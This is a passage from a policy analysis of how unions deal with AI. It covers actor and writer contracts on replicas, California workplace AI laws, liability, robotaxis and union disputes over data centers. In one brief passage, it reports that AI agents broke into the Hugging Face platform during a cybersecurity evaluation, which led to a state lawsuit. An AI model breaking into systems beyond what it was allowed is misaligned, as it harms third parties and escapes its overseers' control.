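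The rules are looser for what the contract calls an "independently created digital replica". In video games, this is a replica that a company makes from material outside the agreement, such as a podcast interview, or by typing a performer's name into an AI tool. The company generally needs consent, but the agreement sets minimum pay only for real-time dialogue. The law firm Davis+Gilbert expects the potential savings to lead more producers to use AI tools (*SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement*, 2025). It also notes that the replica rules apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as the performer, a phrase the agreement does not clearly define. A company could blend several voices and argue that none is identifiable.

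The 2026 film and television contract closed a similar gap in pay. Studios that use an independently created replica must now pay at least the day performer rate. They also owe residuals, the payments for reuse of a film or program, wherever a live performance would have earned them. The contract also covers replicas that a studio makes from ordinary footage without scanning anyone. Members approved it with 91.4% of the vote, according to Screen Daily.

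Two other changes address ways studios could avoid asking for consent. The 2023 contract let them alter a performance digitally without new consent if the result stayed within what had been "scripted, performed and/or recorded". A producer could have written a new script afterward and claimed that it counted. Now a script counts only if the performer had received it by the day of the scene. For productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027, studios will also need consent before they use a replica to dub a performance into another language.

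| | Film and television, 2023 | Video games, 2025 | Film and television, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Required for replicas, but not for dubbing | Separate signature and a specific description of the use | Extended to dubbing for productions filming from July 2027 |
| Pay for independently created replicas | Negotiable, with no minimum | Negotiable, except for real-time dialogue | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals where they apply |
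| Disclosure | Notice to the union before using a synthetic performer | Report on replica use within 90 days of release | Stricter schedule for that notice, plus notice of certain training licenses |

Replicas could also weaken strikes, because a studio could keep filming with copies of striking actors. The 2026 contract forbids this when the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Video game performers can suspend their consent during a strike.

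The studio must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan a performer, but it does not have to volunteer the reason. Nothing in the published summary would prevent a producer from hiring someone else when a performer refuses. The new terms do more to limit how a studio can use a replica than to strengthen a performer's ability to refuse.

### Synthetic performers and AI scripts

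A synthetic performer is harder to regulate because no identifiable person has a right to withhold consent. SAG-AFTRA expected to propose that any production using one pay into a fund what it would have paid an actor for the role, an idea Hollywood called the "Tilly Tax". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios would not accept it because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

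The studios agreed instead to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and said they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer who wants an AI-generated shopkeeper in one scene, for example, must notify SAG-AFTRA, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic adds significant value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator and seek more than the actor's lost wage.

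The comparison with a replica is the most useful part of the rule. Producers often justify synthetics by saying that a scene would be too dangerous or impossible for a person. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that replicas and synthetics could do nearly the same things. A replica could usually perform such a scene too, and the actor it copies would have to consent and be paid.

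The contract does not define "significant additional value". Saving an actor's wage does not obviously benefit the film, but a producer could argue that the money paid for better sets. Crabtree-Ireland thinks this uncertainty will deter studios, as will the process, which he expects to take about a month. That is plausible for a studio that wants a synthetic to play one shopkeeper, but less so for a studio that plans to use synthetics in 20 films and can afford to bring a test case. If an arbitrator accepted that studio's argument, the rule would restrict studios much less.

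The contract also defines a synthetic narrowly, as a character that gives the clear impression of being a real performer, does not resemble an identifiable performer and has no human voice. An AI-generated face with a human actor's voice would seem to fall outside that definition. The contract binds only the companies that signed it, so it does not stop a start-up that hasn't signed from making a film with an entirely synthetic cast.

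Writers have a different problem, since a script has no face or voice to identify its author and copyright does not protect a style. The WGA has focused on how writers work. Its 2023 terms, which the new contract keeps, require companies to tell writers if material they hand over includes AI output and bar companies from making writers use AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. Disclosure matters because a studio might otherwise give a writer an AI draft and pay only for a rewrite, which earns less than an original script. Under the 2023 contract, AI output does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. These terms protect the writers a studio hires, but they do not stop it from hiring fewer because AI is available.

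### Would licensing help individual artists?

Critics often object that licensing rules would mostly enrich large rights holders. An AI company can license a studio's whole catalog in one deal, but negotiating with each of 100,000 illustrators would usually cost more than their pictures are worth to the company. Any single picture is also easy to replace in a dataset of millions, so its owner has almost no bargaining power. The rules might also strengthen the largest AI developers, because only rich companies could afford to license everything. That would conflict with the declaration's principle against AI monopolies.

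The Anthropic settlement partly supports this objection. It covered only books registered with the U.S. Copyright Office by certain deadlines. Large publishers routinely register their books, but many self-published authors never do. Unregistered books earned their authors nothing from the settlement, even if Anthropic had downloaded them from the same pirate library.

SAG-AFTRA replies that artists should bargain over licenses collectively. In its March statement it supported "free-market licensing", combined with its own right to negotiate terms and "fair revenue shares". It had already made agreements in 2024 with three AI voice companies, Replica Studios, Narrativ and Ethovox. The Narrativ agreement lets members license replicas of their voices for audio advertisements, so a little-known voice actor can sell a license on terms the union negotiated.

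Collective bargaining answers the point about individual bargaining power, because an AI company can ignore one voice actor more easily than a whole union. It is a less convincing answer on film revenue, because SAG-AFTRA and the WGA have not yet secured any guaranteed share. It also does not help most illustrators, photographers and novelists, because they usually work as independent contractors. Federal labor law gives contractors no right to bargain collectively, and they may break antitrust law if they fix prices together.

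Collective licensing could reach more artists. Songwriters already use it through organizations such as ASCAP, which license millions of songs together and divide the fees. A similar body for books or pictures would lower the cost of getting permission, though each artist's share might be small. The AFL-CIO has not said whether it would accept such a system, or whether artists could keep their work out of it. If they couldn't, they might be paid for uses they hadn't agreed to. TheWrap reported that SAG-AFTRA's leaders objected to the "opt-out" copyright model of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, because it let the company use works until their owners told it to stop.

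### Data rights and labels

Two of the declaration's principles could partly fill the gap it leaves on creative work. Under one of them, Data Rights and Privacy, a voice actor could ask a company whether it held recordings of their voice and then demand that it delete them. The principle does not mention payment, but a company that wanted to keep the recordings might offer to pay the actor.

This right would still only let the actor object afterward. The actor would first have to find out which companies had the recordings, and deleting a file from a training set does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Lawmakers would also have to decide how the right applies when the recording is part of a film that a studio owns. They would probably exempt the film itself, and would then have to decide whether the exemption covered training on it.

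The other principle, Bot-or-Not Labeling, would require clear labels on AI-generated content that people could reasonably mistake for human work. In the Future of Life Institute's February survey, 77% of voters agreed with it. Labels could help artists commercially, since people who prefer human performances would know which films to choose. But they would not require a studio to hire human actors or stop anyone from cloning a singer's voice. The principle also leaves open how much AI a work may contain before it needs a label. A novel written entirely by AI would clearly need one, but it is less clear whether a film would if a replica speaks three lines in it.

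Labels would be most useful where no union contract applies. A studio under contract with SAG-AFTRA must notify the union before it uses a synthetic performer, but a company outside the agreement has no such duty, and viewers may not be able to tell that the performer is synthetic. A labeling law would apply whether or not a company had signed the contract.

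## Human control and company liability: where labor's demands meet AI safety

Unions and AI safety campaigners both call for human control of AI, but they usually have different systems in mind. Safety campaigners fear loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Unions are more concerned with algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, discipline or dismiss workers. An employer can fully control such software and still use it to treat people badly.

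Labor leaders and AI safety advocates often use almost identical wording. The declaration's first principle is "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable". When California adopted a group of workplace AI laws in September 2026, state labor leader Lorena Gonzalez welcomed them as a way "to ensure human control over this technology" (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of the laws, said in a press release from his office that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". The AFL-CIO's 2026 press release *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* uses "existential risks" to mean harms to workers, such as lost jobs and violations of privacy. Gonzalez's earlier warning of an "existential threat" also referred to harms to workers.

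### Who controls which system

The table pairs the declaration's main control principles with the nearest demands in the AFL-CIO's October 2025 priorities.

| Demand | Who holds the control | Over which system | Against what harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration: override | "Humans", without saying which | Any AI system | AI decisions that people cannot correct |
| AFL-CIO: override without retaliation | The worker who uses the system | Software used on the job | Dangerous errors, and punishment for disagreeing with the software |
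| Declaration: off-switch | The system's operators | Powerful AI systems | A system that keeps running against its operators' wishes |
| AFL-CIO: human review | A reviewer, presumably from the employer | Software that makes decisions about workers | Mistaken or unfair decisions |
| Declaration: independent oversight | Reviewers from outside the industry | Highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control | Development of a system nobody can control |
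| AFL-CIO: right of appeal | The affected worker and whoever hears the appeal | Software that decides on schedules, discipline, pay, hiring or firing | A wrong decision that stands |
| Declaration: no superintelligence race | Presumably governments, guided by scientists and the public | Superintelligence | Permanent loss of control |
| AFL-CIO: bargaining before adoption | The union and the employer | New workplace technology | Job loss and worse conditions |

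Labor's demands and those of AI safety advocates match most closely on overriding AI systems. The Future of Life Institute text calls for people to have the "authority and capacity" to do so. A hospital could meet that demand by letting its chief medical officer overrule the software, even if it fired nurses for trying to do the same. The AFL-CIO wants the workers themselves to have the right to override, especially in "life-or-death situations", and to be protected from retaliation.

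The other pairs differ mainly in scale and timing. An off-switch stops an entire system, while a human review can stop one dismissal and leave the software running. Independent oversight would begin before a company builds a highly autonomous system, whereas a worker can appeal only after the software has made a decision. The prohibition on superintelligence has no real counterpart among labor's demands. The closest is bargaining before adoption, which also lets people object before a system is in use. But a union negotiates over one employer's purchases, and the employer can usually go ahead if talks fail.

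Each set of controls would therefore do nothing about the other side's main problem. Even if managers carefully reviewed every dismissal that software recommended, an AI laboratory could still build a system that resisted shutdown. And an off-switch would not help Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' phone calls at Kaiser Permanente. She told CalMatters that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with technology that scores her empathy (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Kaiser could presumably turn that software off at any time, but Pillion can't. The AFL-CIO's demands would let her find out what data the system collects and have a person review any discipline that followed from a low score.

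Both sets of controls can also fail when the person in charge is not really able to judge. A manager with 200 recommended dismissals to review in an afternoon will approve nearly all of them. An engineer with an off-switch may not realize that a system has started to misbehave. The declaration's word "capacity" and the AFL-CIO's request that people "meaningfully review decisions" both address this problem, but the remedies differ. The manager needs more time and some independence from the boss, while the engineer needs research that is not yet reliable.

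### California's No Robo Bosses bills

California has been the main test of whether labor can make human review a legal requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed McNerney's first attempt, the human oversight bill Senate Bill 7, on 13 October 2025, two days before the AFL-CIO published its priorities. The bill would also have barred businesses from using automated systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

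Newsom shared the concern behind the bill but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, said Newsom also thought the bill duplicated existing regulation.

Labor leaders then warned Newsom that his decisions on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. McNerney's second attempt, Senate Bill 947, passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

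Suppose a delivery company's software recommends dismissing a driver for slow routes. Under the new law, the company may not act on that recommendation alone. If it relies "primarily" on the software, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews or the personnel file. The reviewer might find that roadworks had slowed the driver all month. If the company still dismisses the driver, it must disclose in writing that it primarily used AI, describe the data the system used and name a person who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The driver can also ask to see the data, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026).

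Because of the word "primarily", an employer could describe the software's score as one factor among several and argue that it owed neither a corroborating review nor a notice. The law also covers only discipline and dismissal, while the AFL-CIO wants review of decisions on schedules, pay and hiring as well. And a contact who explains a decision is less useful than an appeal to someone who can reverse it.

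Newsom signed several related bills on the same day. One bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Another bars employers from using AI surveillance to predict workers' emotional states or collect data from their brains. It protects employees directly, whereas the declaration's principle on psychological privacy protects only "users". It is unclear whether the law would cover software like Kaiser's, since an empathy score might measure how a worker sounds to callers rather than what the worker feels.

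Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for, by Johnson's count. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, is enthusiastic about the package but notes that legislators weakened some of the bills to get them through. Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. That bill came closest of all the California proposals to the AFL-CIO's demand for a say before adoption.

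Other states may follow California. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts labor federation, called on her state to act and described California as the first to pass meaningful legislation on AI in the workplace. That is slightly overstated, because an Illinois law in force since January 2026 already forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. California went further by requiring human review before certain dismissals.

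### Who pays when AI does harm

The declaration and the AFL-CIO are closer on liability than on control, since both want companies to pay for the harm their systems cause. The No Liability Shield principle applies to whoever deploys an AI system. It would stop an employer from answering a discrimination claim by saying the software made the choice. The Developer Liability principle would hold companies that build or use AI systems liable for defects, misrepresentation of what a system can do, and inadequate safety controls. The AFL-CIO wants "significant financial penalties" to encourage safer systems and to compensate people for harm.

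When the AFL-CIO demands liability for "AI systems that harm workers and the public", it presumably means the companies, which it names in the previous sentence. Software has no money and cannot be sued. Taken literally, the demand would also conflict with the declaration's principle against legal personhood for AI.

Developer Liability may be more useful to injured workers than No Liability Shield. American employers provide workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work regardless of fault but generally stops employees from suing their employer. A warehouse worker who hurts their back trying to meet quotas set by software usually cannot sue the warehouse, but may be able to sue the company that made the software. Under Developer Liability, time limits on lawsuits would also allow for harms "emerging over time", which could help because back injuries often develop over years.

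The declaration goes further on punishment by proposing criminal penalties for executives when a company makes a prohibited product aimed at children or its system causes catastrophic harm. An executive whose software wrongly fired 5,000 people would probably not face prosecution under either provision. The AFL-CIO mentions only money in its passage on liability. Financial liability is a reasonable deterrent when a company can afford to pay for the damage, but a poor one against a catastrophe. A company worth $50 billion would lose everything in a $50 billion disaster, so it has no greater financial reason to prevent one that costs a hundred times as much. This is a good reason to combine liability with prison sentences and review before development.

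California law already includes part of the No Liability Shield principle. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *AB 2575* (2026).

California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far a developer's liability extends when its systems do something nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Those allegations closely match the third ground in Developer Liability. OpenAI might have trouble arguing that its agents acted on their own, because of the ban on that defense. But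 the ban applies to harm "to a plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not the state's. The case does not concern employment, but if the court decides what safeguards a developer owes the public, lawyers for injured workers will be able to cite the decision.

### A nurse who overrides the software

The two agendas overlap most in hospitals, because an AI error there can kill a patient and a nurse can lose a job for disagreeing with the software. The committee's analysis describes a real case in which a hospital trained AI models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to identify those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients, because asthmatics in the data had died less often than other patients. But that was because doctors knew the danger and gave them extra care.

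The hospital found the error in testing. Suppose it had instead put the model into use, and the model advised a nurse to send home a patient with asthma and pneumonia. The nurse overrides the advice and calls a doctor, and the patient recovers. Nobody is liable for an injury because none occurred, but that leaves open whether the hospital can discipline the nurse for ignoring its system.

Suppose the nurse follows the advice and the patient dies. The family sues the hospital and the developer, and both reply that a competent nurse would have noticed the mistake. They argue that the nurse's failure was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between their conduct and the death. If the court agrees, they owe nothing for the faulty software.

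The California Nurses Association and the state labor federation sponsored a bill to deal with both situations. The June text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have banned retaliation against a worker based "solely" on overriding or relying on clinical software, and would have abolished the superseding cause defense in such cases. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* described the second provision as a way to stop companies from scapegoating health workers.

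| | The nurse overrides the advice and the patient recovers | The nurse follows the advice and the patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration | "Humans" may override AI, but the nurse's job has no protection | Hospital and developer liable, but free to blame the nurse |
| The AFL-CIO's priorities | Nurse protected from retaliation | Employer and AI company liable, with financial penalties; nothing specific on blaming the nurse |
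| Assembly Bill 2575 (vetoed) | Nurse protected if the override was the only reason for discipline | Hospital and developer cannot use the nurse's failure to escape liability altogether |
| California law since September 2026 | Hospital must take reasonable steps to preserve the nurse's judgment, but with no specific protection for overrides | Companies may not blame the AI for acting autonomously, but may still blame the nurse |

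Under the bill, courts could still have considered the nurse's conduct when dividing the blame. If a jury awarded $1 million and put 50% of the fault on the hospital, 30% on the developer and 20% on the nurse, the developer would owe $300,000 in a simple split. The hospital would normally pay the rest, including the nurse's share, because employers are generally responsible for their employees' mistakes. If the developer succeeded with a superseding cause defense, it would owe nothing.

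The second situation also shows a danger in the demand for human control. The more authority a person has to override a system, the easier it is to blame that person when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Declaration's "No Liability Shield" provision stops companies from avoiding liability by blaming their AI, but they can still blame the person who was supposed to supervise it.

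Hospitals, health plans and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed the bill. Their coalition warned in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that health workers could ignore potentially life-saving information without review or supervision, and that hospitals would risk liability if they disciplined a worker whose override had harmed a patient. The first concern is serious, since software will sometimes be right when a nurse is wrong, and more often as it improves. The second seems overstated, at least for the June text, which preserved every worker's duty to meet the normal standard of care. A hospital could have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment, though not for the override alone. But the override and the careless treatment would often be the same act, and someone would have to decide whether the hospital had disciplined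 the nurse for the override or for the carelessness.

The bill would have given that job to the state's Labor Commissioner. Newsom vetoed it on 30 September because, he said, the commissioner's office lacked the expertise to decide questions about clinical standards. His message did not mention the liability provision, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by the clinician Azra Bihorac. Legislators could therefore reintroduce that provision separately without answering any published objection from the governor.

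Newsom did sign Assembly Bill 1979, a second bill sponsored by the nurses. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment and bars AI from doing work reserved for licensed professionals. Bihorac points out that the law leaves open what happens when a clinician's judgment means resisting a system the hospital has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

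### Safety drivers in robotaxis

Teamsters president Sean O'Brien wants the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi, Axios reported. A safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over if something goes wrong. The rule would give each vehicle a human override and preserve a job, so it could appeal both to people who fear uncontrolled machines and to people who drive for a living.

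Local campaigns combine job protection and safety in different proportions. Minneapolis is considering requiring a human behind the wheel in Waymos, and Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, reports that protecting drivers' jobs is an even bigger motive than safety. In August 2026, Teamsters California sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over new rules that let companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026).

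Crash data on robotaxis do not support the safety argument for human control very well. In a 2025 study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, researchers at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, analyzed 56.7 million miles its cars drove with no one behind the wheel through January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but the differences in injuries are too large to dismiss. The mileage was too small to show much about deaths, because Americans have about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, and average driving over the same distance would have led to fewer than one.

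The study compared driverless cars with ordinary drivers, not with robotaxis that carry a safety driver. Those could in theory be safer still, but people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticized Uber's poor oversight of its drivers. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Like the nurse who follows bad advice, the safety driver was formally in control and easy to blame.

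Opponents also argue that unions are holding back useful technology. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion article from a free-market think tank, calls the truck lawsuit a new, obstructionist course for a union that had adapted to earlier changes in transportation. Cost strengthens the objection, because a company that had to pay for both the self-driving system and a driver would have little reason to run robotaxis. Requiring a driver would therefore work almost like a ban. If the cars do cause fewer injuries than human drivers, more people would be hurt under such a ban.

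A new California law will increase human control of robotaxis without putting a driver in each car. From 2028, it will require companies to provide stronger operator support and will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Support staff can look after many vehicles, so the law addresses stranded cars but saves few driving jobs. The best argument for a safety driver in a robotaxi is therefore about employment, and unions would be more convincing if they made it openly. The safety argument is stronger for heavy trucks, because a loaded truck can do far more damage than a car and Waymo's results do not cover trucks.

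### Present harms and extreme risks

Some critics of AI think labor should keep its distance from groups like FLI because warnings about extinction distract from harms that are already happening. FLI has faced this criticism since March 2023, when it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, known for an influential paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers. They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from the companies responsible.

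The argument is plausible because legislatures have limited time and campaigners have limited money. A company might even prefer years of debate about superintelligence, which would cost it little, to a law on dismissals that would take effect soon.

There is some evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophic AI risks distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but not less worried about present harms. These results are reassuring about public opinion, but they cannot show how lawmakers or donors divide their attention.

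California's 2026 session is better evidence about lawmakers. The legislature passed the workplace bills and, in the same session, a pair of bills by McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on the most advanced AI models. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills on monitoring AI models that September. These are apparently the same pair. He also approved a requirement for gene synthesis companies to verify their customers on the day he signed the workplace laws, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Concern about catastrophes evidently did not stop lawmakers from acting on work. Congress passes far fewer laws, so it would be more likely to choose between the two.

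FLI has also addressed present harms. The Economic Policy Institute published a letter to Congress about discrimination and workers' rights that both FLI and the Tech Institute signed.

People who reject the distraction argument often add that both problems require the same oversight powers, which is partly true. A regulator needs to be able to inspect a system, demand records of accidents and stop its use, whether the system schedules nurses or designs viruses. Both kinds of oversight also depend on insiders who report problems. The AFL-CIO wants whistleblower protection for workers who report harmful AI, and California's 2025 law on advanced models protects some employees of AI companies who report catastrophic risks. The declaration has no principle on whistleblowers, which is surprising for a coalition worried about secretive companies, and labor could help add one.

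But legal powers are only useful to people who know how to use them. Newsom vetoed the nurses' bill because he did not think a labor official could judge clinical decisions. That official would be even less able to tell whether an advanced model could resist shutdown, and an expert on advanced models might know nothing about unfair dismissal. One law could give the same powers to several agencies, each with its own specialists. If a single agency had to do everything, the distraction problem could return when it set its budget. For example, if it had 20 inspectors, 2,000 complaints about dismissals and one credible warning about a dangerous model, it would have to decide which to investigate first. Neither the declaration nor the AFL-CIO's priorities offer guidance on that choice.

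## Where unions disagree about AI

Workers in AFL-CIO unions can want different AI laws because AI affects their jobs differently. An electrician who wires data centers earns a living from AI's growth, while an office worker may lose a job to the software that runs in them. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, quotes Arthur Wheaton, a labor specialist at Cornell University, on why unions will never all agree: "One loses, the other might gain."

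### Construction unions and the data center boom

Data centers, which train and run AI models, are one of the few parts of American construction still growing. Companies spent more than $6.5 billion on building them in July 2026, a monthly record, and $133 billion over two years, according to Census Bureau figures in *Construction’s Data Center Gamble* (Erlich, 2026). That is 9% of private construction other than housing. Excluding data centers, spending in this category was nearly 8% lower in June than a year earlier (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*).

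Contractors usually hire construction workers for one project and lay them off when it ends, so a good hourly wage does not guarantee a good annual income. A large data center can provide years of work at one site, often with overtime. One apprentice electrician near Washington, D.C., earns $43 an hour and had just gone up to 60 hours a week, according to an NPR report carried by the public radio station KTTZ (2026). Even if the 20 extra hours paid only time and a half, that would be $3,010 a week. Close to half of the work in the apprentice's union local is now at data centers.

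Data center work also brings money into the unions' benefit funds. United Association's *Are you interested in long-term work on The Barn Data Center Project?* (2026), a plumbers' union flyer for a site in Michigan, offers a wage of $53.15 an hour in a total package of $80.18. Most of the remaining $27 an hour presumably goes to benefits such as pensions and health care.

AI companies need these workers and have made agreements with their unions. On 11 March 2026, a week after the declaration came out, OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada. NABTU (2026) said it and OpenAI would support union apprenticeships and work together on labor standards, safety, policy and "project entitlement", which means getting permission to build. The announcement does not mention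 workers whose jobs AI might eliminate.

The first project under this arrangement is the Michigan site, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI known as The Barn. NABTU announced a labor agreement for it on 20 April. NABTU's 14 unions will build the campus with more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices, according to *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026). Google and Meta made training agreements with construction unions that summer.

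The companies also get political support from unions. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reports that unions lobbied against a statewide moratorium in Maine, stricter standards in Illinois and the end of a sales tax exemption in Virginia. In September, the electricians' and plumbers' unions joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a group that opposes moratoriums. In its launch announcement, the group, American Infrastructure Alliance (2026), calls itself the first nationwide coalition of labor and business in this field.

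Estimates of how much of the boom is union work vary widely. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' union, told Levy that its members work on more than 90% of American data center projects. A contractors' association put the union share of the workforce at roughly a third, as in other commercial construction. Both figures can be right, because a project counts toward the first even if union plumbers work beside nonunion electricians.

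### Teachers who use AI and want rules for it

The AFT signed the declaration and accepts money from AI companies. In 2025 it announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center for teachers in New York City, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Real News. AFT president Randi Weingarten said the United Brotherhood of Carpenters and other unions had inspired the idea.

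The two decisions are compatible because Weingarten has asked for safeguards on AI in schools, not its removal. Teachers also have less reason than performers to expect AI to replace them outright, since somebody still has to look after the children. If AI is going to be in classrooms anyway, a union can reasonably want to run the training itself.

The funding still creates a conflict of interest. A company that pays for teachers' training may gain customers, and a union may hesitate to criticize its funders. But $23 million is only about $12 for each of the AFT's nearly 2 million members, and the union later signed a declaration that would make AI companies liable for harm and prohibit superintelligence. The funding has evidently not kept the union from speaking out, although it could influence what the academy teaches.

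### Nurses, office workers and drivers

Other unions are more worried about AI. Some hospitals use software to calculate how many hours of nursing each patient needs, which affects staffing, and to automate patient handoffs between shifts. Nurses say the software misses things an experienced nurse would see. Hsu (2026) reports in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that the nurses' union, National Nurses United, has persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over these systems but has not been able to stop their use.

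A nurse may keep the job and want more control over the software, and a performer may license a replica for a fee. A driver has much less to negotiate over. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey that the "value proposition" of robotaxis is to get rid of the driver. This helps explain why the Teamsters union, which is outside the AFL-CIO, wants the law to require a person in the vehicle. Office workers are in between, because AI may take over part or all of a job.

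Unions agree far more about the treatment of workers. In an AFL-CIO survey of 1,200 workers, 95% wanted humans to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know whether AI was monitoring them. Requiring a hospital to tell its nurses about surveillance doesn't hurt electricians, so the federation can campaign for such rules without offending the construction unions.

### The fight over a moratorium

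Unions disagree about data centers because one union's demand would take away another's work. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause construction until federal safeguards were in place. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists the nurses, the flight attendants and the American Association of University Professors among the bill's supporters. But Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that the flight attendants had not formally endorsed it by June.

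| Union | Members' main interest | Position |
|---|---|---|
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Building and equipping data centers | Opposes any ban on construction |
| AFT | Using AI in schools under clear rules | Does not support the moratorium |
| National Nurses United | Safe staffing and control over clinical decisions | Endorses the bill |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Protection from monitoring and job loss | President favors a slowdown, but no formal endorsement by June |
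| Office and Professional Employees International Union | Keeping office jobs | President opposes data center construction |

The AFT is divided, since the professors' association that endorsed the bill is one of its affiliates. In April, Weingarten appeared beside Sanders at an event for the moratorium, but she later said the AFT had not called for one. "At this point, we are deferring to the AFL-CIO," she told reporters.

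Public opinion has moved toward the moratorium's supporters. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March to 61% in July, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July.

Two union officials then argued in newspapers over whether to support data centers. Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of an electricians' local near Washington, wrote in The New York Times in August that people who want to keep streaming movies, banking online and using chatbots should support them. Tyler Turner, the president of the office workers' union, replied in The Guardian in September that labor should unite against building data centers because of the technology they make possible. Mills Rodrigo describes both articles.

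Slaiman's point about everyday services is a better defense of existing data centers than of new ones. Streaming and online banking already work, and much of the new construction is for AI, as AFSCME, the public employees' union, noted in its resolution *Data Centers* (2026). The construction unions' argument about jobs is stronger. A moratorium would take work from identifiable people almost immediately, at a time when other private construction is shrinking, and nobody knows how many jobs it would save elsewhere.

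Opponents answer that the construction jobs are temporary. *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle, & Related Digital* (Michigan Governor's Office, 2025) projects that the Michigan campus will create 2,500 union construction jobs but only 450 permanent jobs on the site. Slaiman told Hsu that the union has contracts for years ahead and that its members will keep upgrading the equipment. That is plausible, and a count of permanent staff may leave out electricians who return every few years. But the upgrade work depends on AI companies continuing to spend at close to the present rate.

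McManus also defends taking the work by arguing that if the plumbers refused it, "the data centers would still be getting built". This is a good argument against a boycott, because contractors could hire nonunion plumbers. It does not apply to Sanders's bill, which would stop union and nonunion construction alike. Unions would also have no reason to lobby against moratoriums if governments could not stop construction.

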